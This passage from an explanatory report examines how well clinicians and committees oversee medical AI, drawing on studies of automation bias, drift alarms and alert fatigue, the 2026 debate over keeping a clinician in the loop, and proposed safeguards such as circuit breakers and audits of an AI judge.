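Mistakes also get through in real treatment. *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training* notes that incidents occur despite formal risk analysis. It also cites a later quality review of STRASS, a trial of conventional radiotherapy for sarcoma. The review found that about 25% of cases deviated from requirements for covering the target.

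Some errors arise after the last human approval. Certain machines move metal leaves during treatment to keep the beam on a moving tumour, too fast for anyone to approve each movement. In *Retrospective log‐based quality assurance of real‐time MLC adaptation*, Crowe and Kairn wrote software to check the machine logs from 1,566 such treatments. Their software found a rare error that approving the plan could not have prevented, and the manufacturer then corrected it worldwide.

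These radiotherapy studies show that trained specialists with the power to refuse a plan can miss a large share of errors. They don't show how many injuries approval prevents, because radiotherapy also lacks a comparison between approved and unapproved plans.

### What clinicians do with wrong output

Experiments on automation bias have larger samples, though they test case review. The most relevant is a randomised study that included systematically wrong AI output, such as a model might produce after a harmful shift. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without AI, they were 73.0% accurate.

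A standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it explained its prediction with a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced it. Systematically biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians still followed the predictions even though the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

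The study shows that explanations don't reliably help clinicians spot a faulty model within a single case. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, too few to reveal a pattern, so we don't know whether they would notice the bias over several weeks.

Readers can also keep trusting a system whose performance has changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This resembles a regime shift, although the researchers designed the first phase only to build trust.

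| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly. The experiment measured accuracy on each image, not whether anyone realised the system had become unreliable. An error rate of 30% is also much higher than most hospitals would accept. Rarer errors might do less damage overall but be harder to notice.

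Clinicians can also miss errors in AI-drafted text. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two-thirds of these, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

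Training does not eliminate the effect. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the participants, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 14 points lower, after adjustment, than the group whose recommendations had no deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the loss. It also had no group without AI, so the flawed advice may not have been worse than no advice.

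Warnings about particular cases look more promising. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with three deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the system's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on three other language models' judgement. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The design resembles Stanford's monitor for brain scans, which also compares several models. The result is some evidence that clinicians can use such warnings, although the trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light.

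### Evidence that clinicians don't simply follow AI

Two studies of real use found less deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's content. But the comparison included no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether they would have rejected wrong content.

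Seventy-five professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). They didn't accept every draft, but they may have rejected good and bad drafts alike, and silent failure is a problem only if clinicians accept bad ones. The system also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, 80% of the total, which added to the work of reviewing.

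### Too many alarms

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop checking them carefully. In the earlier example, only 16 of 114 alarms were real, so a reviewer who dismissed all of them unread would be right 86% of the time but would miss every harmful shift.

Poor detector settings make this worse. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested several detectors in simulated 30-day monitoring periods. One was the population stability index, which compares how often values fall into each of several ranges. It raised frequent false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 observations. At 100 patients a day, the ward would therefore do better to test every few days than every day.

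The paper warns that engineers start to ignore or disable frequent alerts, but it did not measure this. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, still lists alert fatigue as an open problem, along with the need to merge alerts from a single failure. If a broken data feed sets off ten monitors, a reviewer needs one message about the feed. Most of what is known about alert fatigue in hospitals concerns alerts about patients, such as those that Michigan's nurses found excessive. No study seems to have measured how the frequency of drift alarms affects reviewers' accuracy.

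Drift can also overload reviewers by creating more cases for them to check. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a system that handles easy cases automatically and sends risky ones to a fixed team of experts. Suppose an expert can review 12 cases a day on average and normally receives 9. If arrivals and review times vary at random, the average case takes a third of a day, including waiting. If drift raises arrivals to 11.5 a day, the average rises to two days, and at 12 or more the queue grows without limit.

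Wang and Rachev prove that the best policy sends fewer borderline cases to the experts when the queue is long, and more when the AI has become less reliable. They also identify a limit beyond which no policy can maintain safety with the available staff. But their model assumes that the AI's current reliability is always known, which is not true during a silent failure. It also assigns no penalty to the experts' mistakes. Real hospitals may therefore reach the limit sooner than the model suggests.

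### From single cases to alarms and updates

Unlike the clinicians in these experiments, a committee reviewing an alarm can take days instead of minutes, collect new labels and ask several specialists. With 300 new patients, the second check described earlier would distinguish a doubled error rate from a normal one about 99% of the time, which no clinician can do from one patient's chart.

Approving a retrained neural network is also harder than approving a diagnosis, which a doctor can check against the patient's symptoms. Nobody can check the network by reading its parameters, so the approver has to rely on a test report, which software may also have produced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is difficult to verify.

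Automation bias affects the two tasks differently. In alarm review, the machine output is a warning, so too much trust leads to unnecessary updates. Too little trust, after many false alarms, leads to the greater danger, which is a missed shift. In update approval, the machine output is a report that favours the new version, so too much trust lets a bad update through. In the earlier faulty-interface example, the harmful update scored better on the recorded outcomes, so an approver who trusted the score would release it. A doctor who knew that no new treatment had come into use could ask why deaths had halved, but only if shown the change in deaths as well as the improved score.

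Nobody knows the net effect of these differences. If a detector caught 70% of harmful shifts and reviewers recognised 55% of those, matching the detection rate in the study of chart rounds, about 62% of all harmful shifts would go uncorrected. If reviewers did as badly as the physicians editing messages, about 77% would. These calculations describe hypothetical reviewers and are not forecasts.

Automation bias in case review can also mislead a committee that monitors how often clinicians override the model. If clinicians follow a faulty model, as many did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, overrides may barely rise. A hospital that treats few overrides as a sign that the model is working well could then miss the failure.

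### The 2026 debate

Critics of keeping a clinician in the loop base their arguments on these limits. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a BMJ article, argues that this form of oversight moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist thinks a thyroid nodule looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while overriding it may make the doctor liable for the delay if the tool was right. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) similarly argues that research shows clinicians are poorly prepared for this burden, and that standards for AI should allow for differences between the people who use it.

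Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in a *Lancet* viewpoint, excerpted with its summary in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). They call the oversight symbolic because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce it to a cursory approval. They also argue that a single reviewer may miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. Part of their remedy is to let communities suspend harmful systems and to make institutions liable rather than individual clinicians. This matters for a drifting model because a doctor who sees one affected patient a week can't establish that a group is being harmed, while the hospital has the data to do so.

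Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that physicians are uniquely placed to notice subtle or local failures that automatic monitoring misses, and that hospitals should make it easy to report them during routine work. The nurse who knew about the closed surgical ward in the earlier example was in such a position. But their commentary doesn't measure how often physicians notice drift, and experiments with systematically wrong output suggest that they often don't.

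*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a perspective by Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published in *JAMA* in August 2026, argues instead that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, people who try to correct it will make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the evidence the perspective cites. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, combining people and AI improved results when the people were better on their own and worsened them when the AI was. A separate review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

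The perspective acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of its authors have financial interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Neither point refutes the argument, which rests on doctors making mistakes when they overrule good advice. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) also reports this mechanism from an interview with Emanuel. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that medicine's long experience with quality improvement is a reason for caution.

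The argument depends on whether the model still works. Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians reject 10% of correct outputs and give a wrong answer instead, and that they reject half of wrong outputs and give the right answer instead.

| Model | Correct without review | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|
| Before a shift | 95% | 88% |
| After a shift | 70% | 78% |

Before the shift, review does harm because clinicians see far more correct outputs than wrong ones and reject some of both. Afterwards it helps, and it would still help slightly if automation bias led clinicians to reject only a third of wrong outputs. The *JAMA* argument depends on AI being consistently better, and a harmful shift can therefore undermine it without anyone noticing. Hospitals that wanted to drop case review would need better monitoring and someone to act on it.

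EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99% of physicians in one survey wanted final authority over AI recommendations. That preference doesn't show how well they would use the authority, so surveys like this one don't settle the disagreement.

### Designing sign-off that could work

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen offer a more practical answer in *npj Digital Medicine*, with four conditions for effective oversight listed in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* adopts similar conditions and adds that clinicians must be able to suspend or reverse a decision's consequences. The conditions come from argument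 rather than a trial, but in many of the failures above, one of them was missing. The reviewers of fraud alarms, for example, lacked time. Clalit's team, by contrast, had the knowledge it needed because it could rerun the model.

For the ward, the four conditions might look like this:

| Condition | What the approver would have |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Results for both versions by patient group, and a count of outcomes from a separate source |
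| Time | Working hours set aside for reviews, and a deadline of two days |
| Authority | The right to refuse an update or pause the model without a department's consent |
| Ability to intervene | A working earlier version, and staff ready to return to ordinary rounds |

A deadline alone could encourage careless approval, so the hospital has to decide what happens if the deadline passes without a review. The safest default is probably to keep the model restricted, which avoids both releasing an unchecked update and continuing to use a model that no longer works for some patients. The hospital could also save its most thorough reviews for full retraining by trying smaller changes first, as the cybersecurity project described earlier does. That project starts each cycle with the change that needs the fewest resources and is easiest to reverse, and tries a larger one only after tests show that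 the smaller one isn't enough.

Stopping a model can be automatic even if changing it requires approval. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for AI systems that coordinate care, includes a circuit breaker that automatically limits what the system may do when its monitored results get worse. The breaker changes neither the model nor the clinical guidelines. On the ward, such a breaker could remove the model's flags for surgical patients on the day of the alarm, before anyone had established the cause. False alarms would interrupt a working model, so the hospital would need a quick way to restore it.

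ClinGuard also treats a near-zero rejection rate between its AI components as a reason for immediate review. A hospital could apply the same idea to its human approvers. If 10% of proposed updates were bad and approvers caught 80% of them, the chance of 40 approvals in a row would be under 4%. Such a run would mean either the updates were unusually good or the approvers were missing the bad ones. The hospital could check which by planting a few bad updates, as researchers do with radiotherapy plans, and seeing whether the approvers caught them.

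None of these measures helps with shifts that raise no alarm, but clinicians can look for those too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers clinical systems, such as AI scribes, in which a second AI, the judge, scores the outputs. It proposes that clinicians audit a random sample of cases and that a CUSUM chart track how often they disagree with the judge. If clinicians start to find missing follow-up instructions in notes that the judge still scores highly, the chart will rise.

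Suppose clinicians audit ten cases a day, and a shift raises their rate of disagreement from 10% to 20%. If the alarm is set to allow one false alarm a year, the earlier formula gives a detection delay of about 185 audits, or 18 to 19 days. The clinicians would have to assess each case before seeing the judge's score, because automation bias could otherwise hide the disagreement. The method suits notes and images, which a clinician can assess immediately. For the ward's deterioration predictions, auditors would still have to wait for the outcome.
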